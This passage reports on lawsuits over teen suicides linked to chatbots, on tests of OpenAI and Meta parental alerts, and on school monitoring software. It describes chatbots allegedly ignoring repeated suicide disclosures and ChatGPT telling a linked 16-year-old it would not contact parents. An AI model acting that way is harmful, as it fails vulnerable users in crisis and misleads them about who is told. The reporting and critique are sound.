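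According to the family's complaint, she told the chatbot "almost daily" that she was contemplating self-harm, Parvez reports in *The hidden dangers of AI therapy for teens*. She also told it several times that she planned to kill herself, and the lawsuit alleges that it offered no resources or help, according to The Star's *AI chatbots sexually abused children in the US* (2025).

The Star also reports that she and Sewell Setzer, who lived in different states, had written the same short phrase in their journals. His lawyers connect the phrase with his chats. A parent could have read it in the journal without access to the phone, but would not have understood it without the chats.

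Her parents sued in federal court in Colorado in September 2025. Character.AI expressed sympathy for the family and said it had invested heavily in safety. The January 2026 settlements also covered Colorado.

### Where each chain broke

| | Adam Raine | Sewell Setzer | Juliana Peralta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs outside the chat | A mark he says he tried to show his mother | Quit his team, falling grades, withdrawal, lost sleep | Isolation, though it is unclear how much of it showed |
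| What parents knew of the chatbot | Found the conversations after his death | That he talked to "an AI bot" | Had never heard of the app |
| What he or she told the chatbot (alleged) | Four attempts and a plan | Suicidal thoughts | Suicidal plans, several times |
| Main failure among the adults | Noticing | Asking, which left the therapist uninformed | The sign or the noticing |

The adults failed at different points, so no single lesson for parents would have covered all three cases. The third row hardly varies because, if the complaints are right, each young person had stated the danger in plain words to a system that recorded them.

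The parents' attentiveness is also partly an allegation. Parents who are suing have legal as well as personal reasons to describe themselves as careful, and "carefully monitored" is Peralta's parents' own description. The tutor and the therapist are firmer evidence, because other people could confirm them. Even so, the Setzer case alone refutes the claim that a parent who pays attention, asks questions and gets professional help will always find out in time.

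### Why court cases cannot give a failure rate

Court complaints come from an unrepresentative sample, so you can't tell from them whether adults usually notice that a teenager is suicidal or hardly ever do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 teenagers tell a chatbot they are suicidal, that adults get help to everyone they notice, all of whom survive, and that one in 100 of the others dies. One teenager dies if adults notice 900 of them, and nine die if adults notice only 100. In both cases, every bereaved family that goes to court will describe adults who did not find out in time.

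The same selection also biases the evidence against the software. If ChatGPT's hundredth suggestion to call a crisis line persuades another boy to do so, nobody sues. These cases therefore can't show how often chatbots help people or how often a safeguard works as intended.

The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how common these cases are. In July, lawyers told the judge that the suits against OpenAI could soon double to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*), but that number partly reflects how many families have found a lawyer. More than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week in early 2026, by OpenAI's figures, and nobody has published how many of them were teenagers in crisis. Some deaths will also never reach a court because no one opened the phone, a point the Raines make about their own case in their complaint.

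Of the eight suits that lawyers first asked the California court to group together, five concern people who died, and living users brought the other three. But a family is unlikely to sue if a father reads his daughter's chat in time and drives her to a clinic, because she has suffered little that a court could compensate and the family has good reason to keep it private.

One of the newer suits suggests that these problems are not limited to 2023. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, after OpenAI had introduced its parental alerts. His father told Focal News that the family knew he used ChatGPT for schoolwork and had never worried about it. The suit alleges that he asked the chatbot whether he should kill himself, and that it did not end the conversation or alert emergency services.

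### When an adult did step in

In the best-documented case of an adult reaching a chatbot user in time, the user was already in serious trouble. In September 2025 a Texas mother, who withheld her name, told a US Senate subcommittee that her teenage son had become paranoid and withdrawn and had begun to harm himself within months of starting to use Character.AI. She noticed his collapse first and only later found the conversations on his phone, which explained it. No software alerted her. Her oversight eventually worked, and by the time she testified he was living in a residential treatment centre. Her family also sued, and the case is on record only because so much had already gone wrong.

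Adults probably often succeed in helping young people, but those cases wouldn't appear in lawsuits. About 250 people in the Dutch gatekeeper survey said they had helped a suicidal young person find support, though the survey wasn't about chatbots.

Evidence about alerts would have to come from the companies. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) mentions "encouraging engagement from families" with its parental controls. That phrase describes families using a feature, but it doesn't show whether a parent opened an alert, talked to the teenager and got them to a doctor.

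## Tests of the alerts that chatbot companies send to parents

OpenAI and Meta have explained how their parental alerts are supposed to work. Neither is known to have published how many alerts it has sent, how often they were right, or what parents did after reading one. The best outside evidence covers only ChatGPT and comes from tests that the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, ran between July and September 2026.

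### From a flagged chat to a parent's phone

OpenAI's alerts work only if the parent's and teenager's accounts are linked. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, either of them can send the invitation, and the other has to accept it. The parent needs a ChatGPT account too, as Consumer Reports points out. A teenager can link to only one parent, so if the parents live apart, one of them gets no alerts. Either side can end the link at any time, which stops the alerts. OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does this.

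Once the accounts are linked, software looks for prompts that suggest a serious risk of self-harm. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, an earlier version of the help page, a small team of trained reviewers then looks for signs of acute distress, and if they find any, the parent gets a text message, an email or a push notification. In September 2026 OpenAI added alerts about disordered eating, which reviewers also check. When no alert arrives, outside testers therefore can't tell whether the software missed the conversation or a reviewer read it and decided not to tell the parent.

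When the alerts launched in September 2025, OpenAI expected that a message might reach the parent several hours after a flag, according to The Independent. The company has since committed to less than one hour, a representative says in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

The parent learns the type of concern but never sees the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff cannot provide it. According to The Independent, Lauren Haber Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth well-being, told Wired that parents should know enough to act while teenagers keep some privacy. OpenAI advises the parent to ask about immediate safety, listen without judgement, and help the teenager contact someone they trust, a professional or a crisis line. QPR teaches much the same sequence in 90 minutes, whereas a parent who receives an alert gets a few lines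 of advice and has probably never practised the steps. The parent also has to raise the subject without knowing what the teenager wrote.

An alert may achieve nothing if the only linked parent is asleep or on a flight, and it is unclear what happens when a parent doesn't respond. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it was working out when to contact the police or emergency services, for example if a life was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent. The help page from the end of November 2026 describes no such step and leaves the emergency call to the parent. OpenAI may have a procedure that the page omits, but families can't plan around it.

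Meta announced similar alerts in July 2026 for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) says that an AI system looks for references to self-harm, including subtle ones, and a person checks every chat it flags. Meta alerts the parent even if the teenager's intent is ambiguous. *Meta will alert parents to teens’ self-harm chats with AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the alert omits the exact message but includes experts' tips on raising the subject.

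Even when there is no emergency, supervising parents can see up to ten topics that their teenager asked Meta's chatbot about in the past seven days, according to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*. The list includes topics that the chatbot declined to discuss (*Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI*, 2026). Parents may find it easier to start a conversation from a topic than from a warning. But teenagers can see the list too, and those who want privacy may use another chatbot.

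| Step | ChatGPT | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting the parent | Invitation that the other person accepts | Instagram supervision |
| Reasons for an alert | Serious self-harm concern, disordered eating, some action over violence | Signs of suicide or self-harm risk |
| Human review | Yes, for self-harm and disordered eating | Yes, for every flagged chat |
| What the parent gets | Type of concern and sources of help | Notice and expert tips |
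| If the parent does not respond | No published follow-up | No published follow-up; contact with emergency services in development |

Neither company lists sexual conversations or growing dependence among its reasons for an alert. Parents who rely on alerts will therefore not be told about these, even if the software and reviewers work perfectly.

Both companies accept that some alerts will be mistaken. Meta's policy on ambiguous cases should reach more teenagers who are at risk, but it will also needlessly frighten more parents. No published figures show the size of either effect, and there is no known outside test of Meta's alerts.

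### Notices about violence

On 13 July 2026 OpenAI began telling parents when it bans a linked teenager's account over violence. OpenAI says these notices are not meant to cover fiction, gaming, discussion of news or politics, general anger or abstract questions. It has since begun adding notices for when ChatGPT takes a milder step, ending a conversation or temporarily suspending an account, because of a serious concern about harm to others. At the end of November, OpenAI was still rolling out these additional notices, and not every family had them.

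Unlike a self-harm alert, a violence notice follows a decision about the account, so the teenager has already lost access to the conversation or to ChatGPT, at least for a time. That may remove a source of encouragement, but it also means OpenAI can no longer see what the teenager is thinking. A banned teenager who moves to another chatbot, or opens a second account without linking it, will not trigger any more alerts from OpenAI.

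OpenAI promises that trained reviewers check self-harm and eating concerns before an alert goes out, but says only that violence notices "may follow a different review process". A parent who gets a violence notice therefore can't assume that a person has read the conversation. The Institute's alert tests dealt with suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, so they don't show whether violence notices arrive when they should.

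Gatekeeper courses only partly prepare a parent for an alert that their son may have threatened a classmate. Listening and asking directly would still help, but the parent also has to think about the classmate's safety.

### How many families link accounts

There is no known published figure for how many families have linked ChatGPT accounts. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, listed the number among the things OpenAI had not disclosed when the teen features launched in August. They also wrote, drawing mainly on social media, that parental controls fail to help most families because people do not understand or adopt them, but they gave no percentage.

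According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company automatically places users in the teen version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. A teenager whose account is not linked to a parent's gets the content restrictions, but the parent gets no alerts. A parent who reads the announcement could reasonably think that alerts are automatic too, and that linking is less important than it is.

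Suppose, with invented numbers, that one teenage user in ten has a linked account and that alerts work in eight out of ten crises on those accounts. Alerts would then reach parents in 8% of all crises. Perfect software and reviewers would raise this to only 10%, while doubling the share of linked accounts would raise it to 16%.

The linked families are also unlikely to be typical, because a teenager has to accept or request the link and can end it later. Teenagers who get on well with their parents are probably more willing to link, and their parents would have been more likely to hear about a problem anyway. Young people who use AI for their mental health because they have nobody they trust enough to confide in seem the least likely to invite a parent.

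Teenagers who register as adults are even harder to reach, because the alerts cover only accounts that ChatGPT treats as a teenager's. Over seven days, Institute testers used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds to send about 1,000 prompts that suggested a much younger user. In some prompts, they wrote that the user was 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version. According to Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, OpenAI replied that its system relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks. The test may therefore have been too short to show that the system fails, but it shows that a 13-year-old can spend at least a week without teen protections.

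### New accounts produced no alerts

For its main test of the alerts, the Youth AI Safety Institute created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history. Testers registered each account with a teenager's age and linked it to a parent's account before the first conversation. They divided the accounts among four invented teenagers: the girl with the abusive father, the two with eating disorders, and a 13-year-old with depression and a history of self-injury that began at age 10.

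Each character had a backstory and instructions for how the disclosures should deepen. The conversations lasted less than five minutes, 15 minutes, 30 minutes or 45 minutes, and two of the characters also had hour-long conversations. Every conversation contained explicit disclosures from the first few exchanges onward, but none produced an alert.

This result is less conclusive than it would be if each account had used a different script, because several accounts shared one. If the system alerted parents in half of such cases, a dozen independent accounts would all fail to produce an alert only about once in 4,000 tries. But if the outcome depended entirely on the script, there would be only four independent cases, and all four would fail about once in 16 tries. The result is still worrying for parents, since none of the characters was a borderline case.

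### The dispute over linking

OpenAI objected that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. Its representative told Tech Times UK that the company uses this time to check the parent's identity, and that the delay happens only once, not before every alert. The check matters because linking a teenager to the wrong adult could be dangerous.

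The Institute reported that OpenAI raised this when reviewing a draft of the findings, and gave the waiting time as about three hours. Testers then checked their accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for more, so the Institute kept its interpretation.

Neither the Institute nor OpenAI published how many accounts had been linked for more than three hours when the conversations began. The delay would explain little if there were ten such accounts, but if there were only two, the test would provide very little evidence about how alerts work on an established link. OpenAI also worded its claim cautiously, writing in a statement in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) that the bulk of the testing "may have begun and concluded" before the controls were active.

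Even if OpenAI is right, the delay is a weakness in the product. Parents may well link accounts because something has just frightened them, and they would then need alerts most on the first evening. OpenAI added the waiting time to its help page only after the Institute's review, so until then parents who saw that the accounts were linked had no reason to think the alerts were not yet working.

The Institute has interests on both sides of this dispute. Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter protection of children and had already rated ChatGPT badly. ABC News reports that it also receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies whose products it evaluates, and OpenAI consulted it on the design of the parental controls. Repeating the test with every account linked a day in advance would do more to settle the dispute than arguing about motives.

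### Four alerts in two longer tests

The linking delay can't explain the Institute's other results, which come from much longer use. Testers entered large sets of mental health prompts on two linked accounts, one before ChatGPT for Teens launched and one afterwards. Both listed the user's age as 13. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline.

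| | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 990 | 450 |
| Judged to warrant a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts | 2 | 2 |
| Subject of the alerts | Suicide or self-harm (both) | One on suicide or self-harm, one on disordered eating |
| Arrival | 3 hours and 3 days after the first crisis-level disclosure | Within an hour of testing on the subject |

The alerts seem to have become faster, but two alerts in each period are too few to establish this. The eating-disorder alert is dated 11 September, one day after OpenAI switched that feature on and more than three weeks after announcing it.

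Neither of the later alerts gave the time of the conversation that triggered it, so a parent couldn't tell whether the teenager had written something alarming ten minutes ago or the day before. OpenAI also sent no second alert on either subject, although testers kept writing about both. A parent might take the silence to mean that the danger had passed.

Only heavily used accounts had produced alerts, so the Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's accumulated history rather than on how serious a message is. If so, a boy like Adam Raine, who sent alarming messages for months, would eventually trigger an alert, but a girl who had used ChatGPT only for homework would not if she first mentioned suicide on the night she planned to act.

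This explanation is plausible but hard to separate from others. The accounts that produced alerts had been linked for longer and were on a paid plan, while the new accounts were free. The first later alert also fits the explanation poorly, because it came on 28 August, three days after the post-launch tests began. Unless testers had already been using that account, it had only days of history. Chance and individual reviewers' judgement may also have played a part.

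### Why the alerts do not give a sensitivity rate

Sensitivity is the share of cases a system detects, not the share of prompts that trigger an alert. All 541 prompts came from one account, so as far as OpenAI could tell, they came from one child. The two alerts therefore don't show that the system catches 0.4% of crises (two divided by 541), or 0.8% after the launch.

Parents can learn that their child is in danger without getting an alert for every alarming message. Lawyers for Adam Raine's family counted 377 messages flagged for self-harm. If OpenAI had alerted his parents only after the first, it would have scored 0.3% by this method, even though that one alert might have been enough.

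The result depends almost entirely on what counts as a case:

| What counts as a case | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Each prompt that warranted a crisis resource | 2 of 541 | 2 of 251 |
| Each account | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

Counting accounts is just as misleading because it makes the system look perfect. One account in each period is too few for a meaningful percentage, and the figure doesn't reflect an alert that arrived three days late.

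The prompts are not independent. Once OpenAI has alerted a parent, it may hold back further alerts about the same problem, so the outcome for one prompt can affect the outcomes for later ones. Reviewers may also have recognised some of the activity as a test, because few real 13-year-olds would send prompts about 13 clinical conditions within several weeks.

Another difference is that the psychiatrists judged whether a reply should point to help, while OpenAI's reviewers judged whether the company should contact a parent, which is a higher bar. A depressed teenager may well need a hotline number without writing anything that meets OpenAI's standard of a serious self-harm concern. Many of the psychiatrists' prompts concerned depression, mania, psychosis or drug use, none of which OpenAI lists as a separate reason for an alert. Its alerts about eating disorders started on 10 September, after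 the pre-launch test had ended.

To measure sensitivity, testers would need many accounts for teenagers at risk, each with a believable history, and would count how many triggered an alert in time. They would also need accounts for teenagers who are not at risk, such as one who writes horror stories or is worried about a friend, to measure specificity. The Institute published no such comparison, so the alerts' specificity is also unknown. OpenAI could ask parents what they found and roughly estimate the share of alerts that were justified.

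The Institute's results show that explicit disclosures can continue for up to an hour without triggering an alert, even on an account that appears to be linked. A parent therefore can't assume that a teenager is safe just because no alert has arrived.

### Sending teenagers to adults instead of hotlines

When no alert goes out, the chatbot's own reply may be the only thing that directs a teenager to help. The Institute tested this with 390 different prompts, which it ran before and after the launch on linked accounts for 13-year-olds. The psychiatrists judged that 201 of them warranted a crisis resource. For those 201, the replies changed as follows:

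| The reply | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Advised the teenager to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Referred to a specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Gave at least one of the previous three | 77% | 74% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

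About 14 more replies recommended an adult, and about 20 fewer named a hotline. The fall in hotline mentions was concentrated in a few subjects. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression, from 64% to 32% on psychosis, and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm. On substance use, it rose from 4% to 58%.

Drops as large as the one for depression are unlikely to be chance, but the teen features may not have caused them. OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between July and September, and the Institute acknowledges that it can't separate the effects of a model change from those of the teen features. According to Fried, OpenAI says its larger-scale data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 over the period. Both findings could be true if more teenagers used ChatGPT once school started, because the number of hotline messages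 could rise even while the share of crisis replies that contain one fell. OpenAI would need to publish that share to answer the criticism.

The Youth AI Safety Institute summarises the later result as ChatGPT missing more than one in four warranted crisis referrals. The scoring doesn't count advice to tell an adult as a referral, and many of the "misses" contained that advice. Since 94% of replies recommended telling an adult and only 74% gave any other resource, at least 20% recommended telling an adult and nothing else. The same calculation for replies before the launch gives a minimum of 10%, though the figure could have been as high as 23%.

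A hotline connects a teenager at any hour to someone whose job is to answer, whether or not a parent has noticed anything. ChatGPT now recommends hotlines less often and adults more often, which leaves more of the later steps to whichever adult the teenager tells. That adult will often have had no gatekeeper training.

Telling a trusted adult is still good advice for many teenagers. If they follow it, the adult doesn't have to notice a hidden sign, the step at which gatekeeping most often fails. An adult can also stay with the teenager, lock away medicines and drive to a clinic, while a hotline number is useless to someone who won't call. Most young people say they would take a personal problem to a trusted adult first.

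But advice to tell a trusted adult helps least when a young person has no such adult. The Institute's 14-year-old with an abusive father needs another source of help, and a suicidal student who expects a bad reaction at home may take the advice as a reason to tell nobody. A reply can easily suggest both a trusted adult and a hotline. The Institute recommends naming a hotline whenever a prompt about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or psychosis warrants one.

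ChatGPT also asked fewer questions after the launch. Nearly all of its earlier replies to the crisis prompts contained at least one question, often about whether the teenager was in immediate physical danger, but only 13% of the later replies did. Many adults find asking the hardest step, and a chatbot that doesn't ask also misses information that could show how urgent the situation is. Clinical reviewers still judged much of the later advice sound. In one conversation about disordered eating, ChatGPT refused to help a 13-year-old hide her behavior from her mother and repeatedly urged her to tell her mother and see a pediatrician.

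In another test, on a linked account for a 16-year-old, ChatGPT told the user that it would not contact parents, although alerts were switched on. This may be literally true, since OpenAI's reviewers, not the chatbot, decide whether to send an alert, but a teenager would probably not draw that distinction. If an alert then reached the parents, the teenager would have good reason to feel deceived, just when the parents needed honest answers from their child.

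## School monitoring software and alerts that go to counselors

ChatGPT's parental alerts work only if a teenager agrees to link accounts, but schools can monitor students without their agreement. Many US districts pay a company to scan what students write on school laptops and accounts, and to alert a counselor or principal when something looks dangerous. The main products include Gaggle, GoGuardian Beacon and Lightspeed Alert.

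Nobody publishes current figures on how many schools use monitoring software. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, a study of monitoring companies' websites, cites a survey in which nine out of ten secondary school teachers said their school monitored students online. *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'*, a Seattle Times and Associated Press investigation (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), reports that one company, Gaggle, covers about 6 million students in roughly 1,500 districts.

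### Who reads a flag and whom they call

All three products first use software to look for signs of self-harm or violence. At Gaggle, an employee then reads each flagged item and the text around it. If the concern seems real, a second employee decides how urgent it is. Gaggle emails the school's chosen contacts about lesser concerns and phones them about an immediate threat. If three attempts to reach them fail and a child's life seems to be in imminent danger, Gaggle asks the police to check on the student, according to its *Student Trust and Privacy Center*.

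GoGuardian's reviewers phone schools only about "active planning", their most urgent category of suicide risk. They send emails about suicidal thoughts, self-harm and research into suicide. GoGuardian's *Escalation Lists* tells schools to have at least two staff on call at any time, all trained in the school's suicide prevention plan, and normally to leave out teachers without mental health training. These alerts should therefore reach a better-prepared group than the staff who take a 90-minute QPR course. According to a GoGuardian sales sheet, reviewers take less than three and a half minutes on average to receive an alert, read it and start contacting the school.

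Lightspeed rates each risk as low, medium, high or imminent. Lightspeed Systems' *Lightspeed Alert* lists a plan, access to a weapon and a goodbye letter among the signs of an imminent threat. When a threat is imminent, Lightspeed's reviewers phone the school's contacts one after another. A school can switch off human review and rely on automatic emails.

| | Gaggle | GoGuardian Beacon 24/7 | Lightspeed Alert |
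|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for a phone call | Immediate threat | Active planning | Imminent threat |
| If no school contact answers | Police check if a life is in danger | Alert marked "Failed to Contact" | Call to police |
| Contact with parents | At night, through an optional service | None | None |

Once an alert is marked "Failed to Contact," the next step is up to the school. GoGuardian tells staff to review such an alert immediately, but staff who did not answer the phone may not be looking at the screen either.

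### Nights and weekends

Students take school laptops home, so some alerts arrive while the counselor is asleep. GoGuardian's reviewers call a "last responder" if nobody else on the school's list picks up. This person has to be reachable at any hour, and GoGuardian asks for personal phone numbers because office lines aren't staffed at night.

Districts can pause Beacon outside school hours or have the night's alerts summarised in one email each morning (GoGuardian, 2025). Lightspeed's reviewers work around the clock, but each district's settings determine whether they watch its alerts at night.

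The *7:190-AP8 Lightspeed Alert Response Procedure*, proposed by the US school district BPS101, requires a principal to review a "high" alert by the end of the school day, or on the next school day if it arrives after hours, so an alert from Friday evening could wait until Monday. Imminent alerts require immediate action, but the instruction to find the student immediately applies only if the student is on campus.

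In January 2026, Gaggle launched a service that takes over at night (Gaggle, 2026). Its crisis counselors phone a parent when a student seems to be in immediate danger, and the school hears about it on the next school day. A trained person on the phone can help the parent judge the situation, which a text message from a chatbot company can't do. But the school counselor, who may know that the student's father is violent, learns of the call only afterwards unless the district has arranged otherwise.

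The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* reports that districts often rely on local police to check on students after hours. Gaggle says it very rarely contacts police itself, doing so in about 0.41% of the incidents it reports to schools. Those incidents make up 0.0036% of the items it scans, and it has said it scans about 10 billion items in a school year. If these figures describe similar years, they amount to 360,000 incidents and nearly 1,500 requests to police a year, not counting any requests that schools made themselves.

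### Which chatbot conversations the software can see

Bloomberg Law's *Monitoring Students’ AI Chats Is a Booming Business* (2025) reports that scanning students' conversations with chatbots is a growing business. GoGuardian Beacon began scanning ChatGPT, Gemini and the companion app Talkie in July 2025. A year later, GoGuardian (2026) said it covered dozens of AI sites and would soon let administrators read students' prompts and the replies. Gaggle also scans ChatGPT and Gemini in the browser, and describes an alert about a message a student typed to a chatbot but had not sent. Lightspeed Alert notifies counselors and administrators of signs of self-harm in AI conversations, according to Lightspeed Systems' *Governing AI in Schools*.

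A counselor may therefore hear about a crisis disclosure even if the chatbot company alerts nobody. But none of the three companies advertises an alert for growing dependence on a chatbot.

Securly, a competitor, analysed nearly 1.2 million student interactions with AI in more than 1,300 districts between December 2025 and February 2026, Education Week reports. It flagged about one in 50 for violence, cyberbullying or self-harm. That is around 24,000 interactions, or an average of 18 per district in under 12 weeks. One student in a long crisis could account for many of them, so the figure doesn't show how many students were at risk. It also doesn't show what share of the flags were right, because the classification is Securly's own.

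The main gap is the student's own phone. Monitoring covers school devices and school accounts. Gaggle can scan a personal laptop while the student is logged in to a school account, and GoGuardian can check school email and Google Docs written on a personal phone. But if a student opens ChatGPT on that phone with a private account, the school's software normally does not detect it. Most young people who use AI use it on their own device.

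Monitoring on school devices has gaps too. Lightspeed Systems' tool for recording students' AI prompts runs on ChromeOS, Windows and macOS, according to the company's *How K-12 Districts Can Monitor Student AI Use Without Blocking It*. For iPads and iPhones, the company lists Google searches and school cloud documents among what it can scan, but does not list chatbot conversations.

Families may struggle to find out what their school's product covers. Gaggle says in the same document that it does not monitor web browsers and that it monitors activity in Chrome, Edge and Safari. The first statement probably refers to private browsing on personal devices, but a parent would have to guess that.

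### False alarms in Kansas and Washington state

The companies do not publish their false alert rates, so the public learns them only where a school keeps its own records. The best figures come from Lawrence, Kansas, where the Associated Press obtained the district's data through a public records request. Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents there in ten months, and school officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*). Homework caused more than 200 of the false alarms.

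By the officials' judgement, the alerts had a positive predictive value of a little over a third. That is about the same as the 35% for school staff in the New York screening study, but the two figures measure different things, because Gaggle's alerts cover violence, nudity and other subjects as well as mental health, and nobody in Lawrence gave the students a diagnostic interview. Some students who were in real trouble may have persuaded officials that they were fine.

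People review Gaggle's alerts before they go out, so the software is not solely responsible for false ones. The reviewers have no background on the student, while a teacher may recognise a flagged passage as last week's assignment. In Lawrence, Gaggle flagged pictures from a photography class as nudity and deleted them from the students' accounts. Copies the students had showed that the flags were wrong. The district later adjusted its settings to reduce false alerts.

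In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle's alerts concerned nearly 2,200 students in one year, about 10% of the district's enrollment. At the district's arts school, the share was about one in four. This may be because arts students write more that resembles a threat or a cry for help. One student there, for example, had written a short story with a mildly violent scene.

Alert rates vary too much between districts for the Lawrence figure to represent all of them. In Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 students, the school safety program received fewer than 500 Gaggle alerts in four years, or roughly one a year for every 800 students. The program may have received only the most serious alerts, in which case the difference in rates is weak evidence about the students themselves.

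None of these districts measured how many students at risk the software missed.

### Whether monitoring prevents suicides

In 2023, RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks from software that monitors students for suicide risk, according to Bryan and Lurye. No study had comprehensively examined how the programs affect youth suicide prevention. Parents, advocates and some school staff told RAND's researchers that they worried about privacy and the lack of research on accuracy, but RAND still considered the software potentially useful, K-12 Dive reports. According to RAND's *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024), understanding of how such programs work is limited.

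A later preprint, *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, compared youth suicide rates in 65 US counties that had used Beacon for a sustained period with rates in 1,236 other counties. It used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much an outcome changed in each group. The two groups had similar rates before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties. The difference remained significant after adjustment for demographics and region.

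This would be a larger effect than the Garrett Lee Smith grants achieved in the year after training. It is also hard to attribute to the software alone. Beacon covers only students whose districts bought it, while a county's suicide rate may include many other young people. If Beacon covered half of a county's young people and all faced the same risk to begin with, it would have had to prevent more than half of the suicides among those it covered. The design also assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without Beacon, but the pandemic came in the middle of the study. As in the Garrett Lee Smith studies, the counties may also have differed in the other help they offered.

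According to the preprint, the study supports only limited causal conclusions. GoGuardian (2025) repeats that caution in its announcement but calls the results promising. The company also writes "We analyzed" when describing the method, which suggests that it may have been involved, so the study should not count as independent evidence.

The companies themselves make much more confident claims. Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025) says the company helped save 1,088 lives in the 2024–25 school year, and GoGuardian estimates that it has kept 18,623 students from physical harm since March 2020. Both counts are unverified, and Gaggle can't know from a message that a student would otherwise have died. Gaggle's report also credits its browser monitoring with detecting 7,528 suicide-related emergencies that it says would not have come to light otherwise, although some of those students may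 have been about to tell a friend.

Gaggle also reports making 26,855 emergency phone calls that year, a more useful figure because it counts something the company did. By Gaggle's own count, about one call in 25 saved a life. It also sent 455,348 alerts about less urgent content, about 17 for every phone call.

### The work that alerts create

Somebody has to read each alert, find the student, talk to them and often phone home. A school counselor in Vancouver said they received three or four alerts a month, which seems manageable. Another district can get more than 2,000 a week, according to its own account in EdTech Magazine (2025). Alerts about suicide jumped when classes were reading *Romeo and Juliet*. The district's IT staff could not keep up, so it hired a full-time technician to review every alert. In a 40-hour week with that many alerts, the technician has less than 72 seconds for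 each one.

Schools faced the same problem long before they monitored laptops. Hallfors, Brodish and colleagues (2006), in *Feasibility of screening adolescents for suicide risk in "real-world" high school settings*, gave a suicide-risk questionnaire to 1,323 students in ten high schools. The questionnaire classified 29% of them as at risk, and school staff stopped the screening after two semesters because they could not follow up with so many students.

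Better accuracy would have only partly solved those schools' problem, because about half of the students the questionnaire identified were at high risk. At the original rate, a school of 1,000 students would have 290 follow-ups, and a perfect filter that kept only the high-risk students would still leave about 145. Each of those students would have good reason to be seen soon, but a single counselor would have trouble seeing them all that quickly.

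Monitoring is unlikely to flag that many students at once, since a student has to write something alarming first, but the comparison shows why the shortage of counselors matters. According to an essay in Time, administrators have turned to monitoring partly because they lack mental health staff. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote RAND's report, told reporters in the Vancouver investigation that without enough counselors, more alerts would not improve suicide prevention.

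Vancouver's latest contract with Gaggle cost $328,036 for three school years, about the price of one extra counselor. This comparison is a strong argument against the software in a small school where one more counselor would make a visible difference. The argument is weaker for a district of about 22,000 students. At the national average caseload, one more counselor there would reduce the number of students per counselor from 376 to about 370, while the software costs around $5 per student a year and also monitors overnight.

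Schools can also fail to act on warnings they receive. In Owasso, Oklahoma, Gaggle sent close to 1,000 alerts in the 2023–24 school year, 168 of them about harassment. Nex Benedict, a nonbinary student there, died by suicide in 2024 after relentless bullying. Federal investigators later found that the district had shown "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment. Better detection would not have solved that problem, because those families had already told the school.

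### Students who were helped and students who were harmed

There are credible accounts of students who got help because of an alert. Lawrence school officials say the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. The Vancouver counselor said that families often don't know about a problem until the school calls, and that Gaggle is good at catching signs of suicide and self-harm. In the Highline district near Seattle, a middle school student who may have been a trafficking victim deliberately wrote messages that Gaggle would flag, knowing a staff member would read them.

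Chele Pierce, another Vancouver counselor, said a false alarm gave her a chance to meet a student she might not have known before. On the communication model, this could help later if the student then feels able to come to her. But being called in over a short story could also make the student less willing to do so.

The worst reported harms came from how adults responded to alerts. In August 2023 a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans in a chat on her school account, after friends teased her about her tan. Gaggle's software flagged the joke, and police arrested her the same morning. Her mother says officers strip-searched the girl and kept her in jail overnight. State law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told the Associated Press that the school should have treated the joke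 as "a teachable moment".

In Polk County, the alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations, about one for every seven alerts, under a Florida law that lets authorities hold someone for a mental health evaluation. The hospitalizations may have saved some of those students' lives. But Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, said that many children remember these examinations as traumatic rather than helpful. Nobody has published how the 72 students fared.

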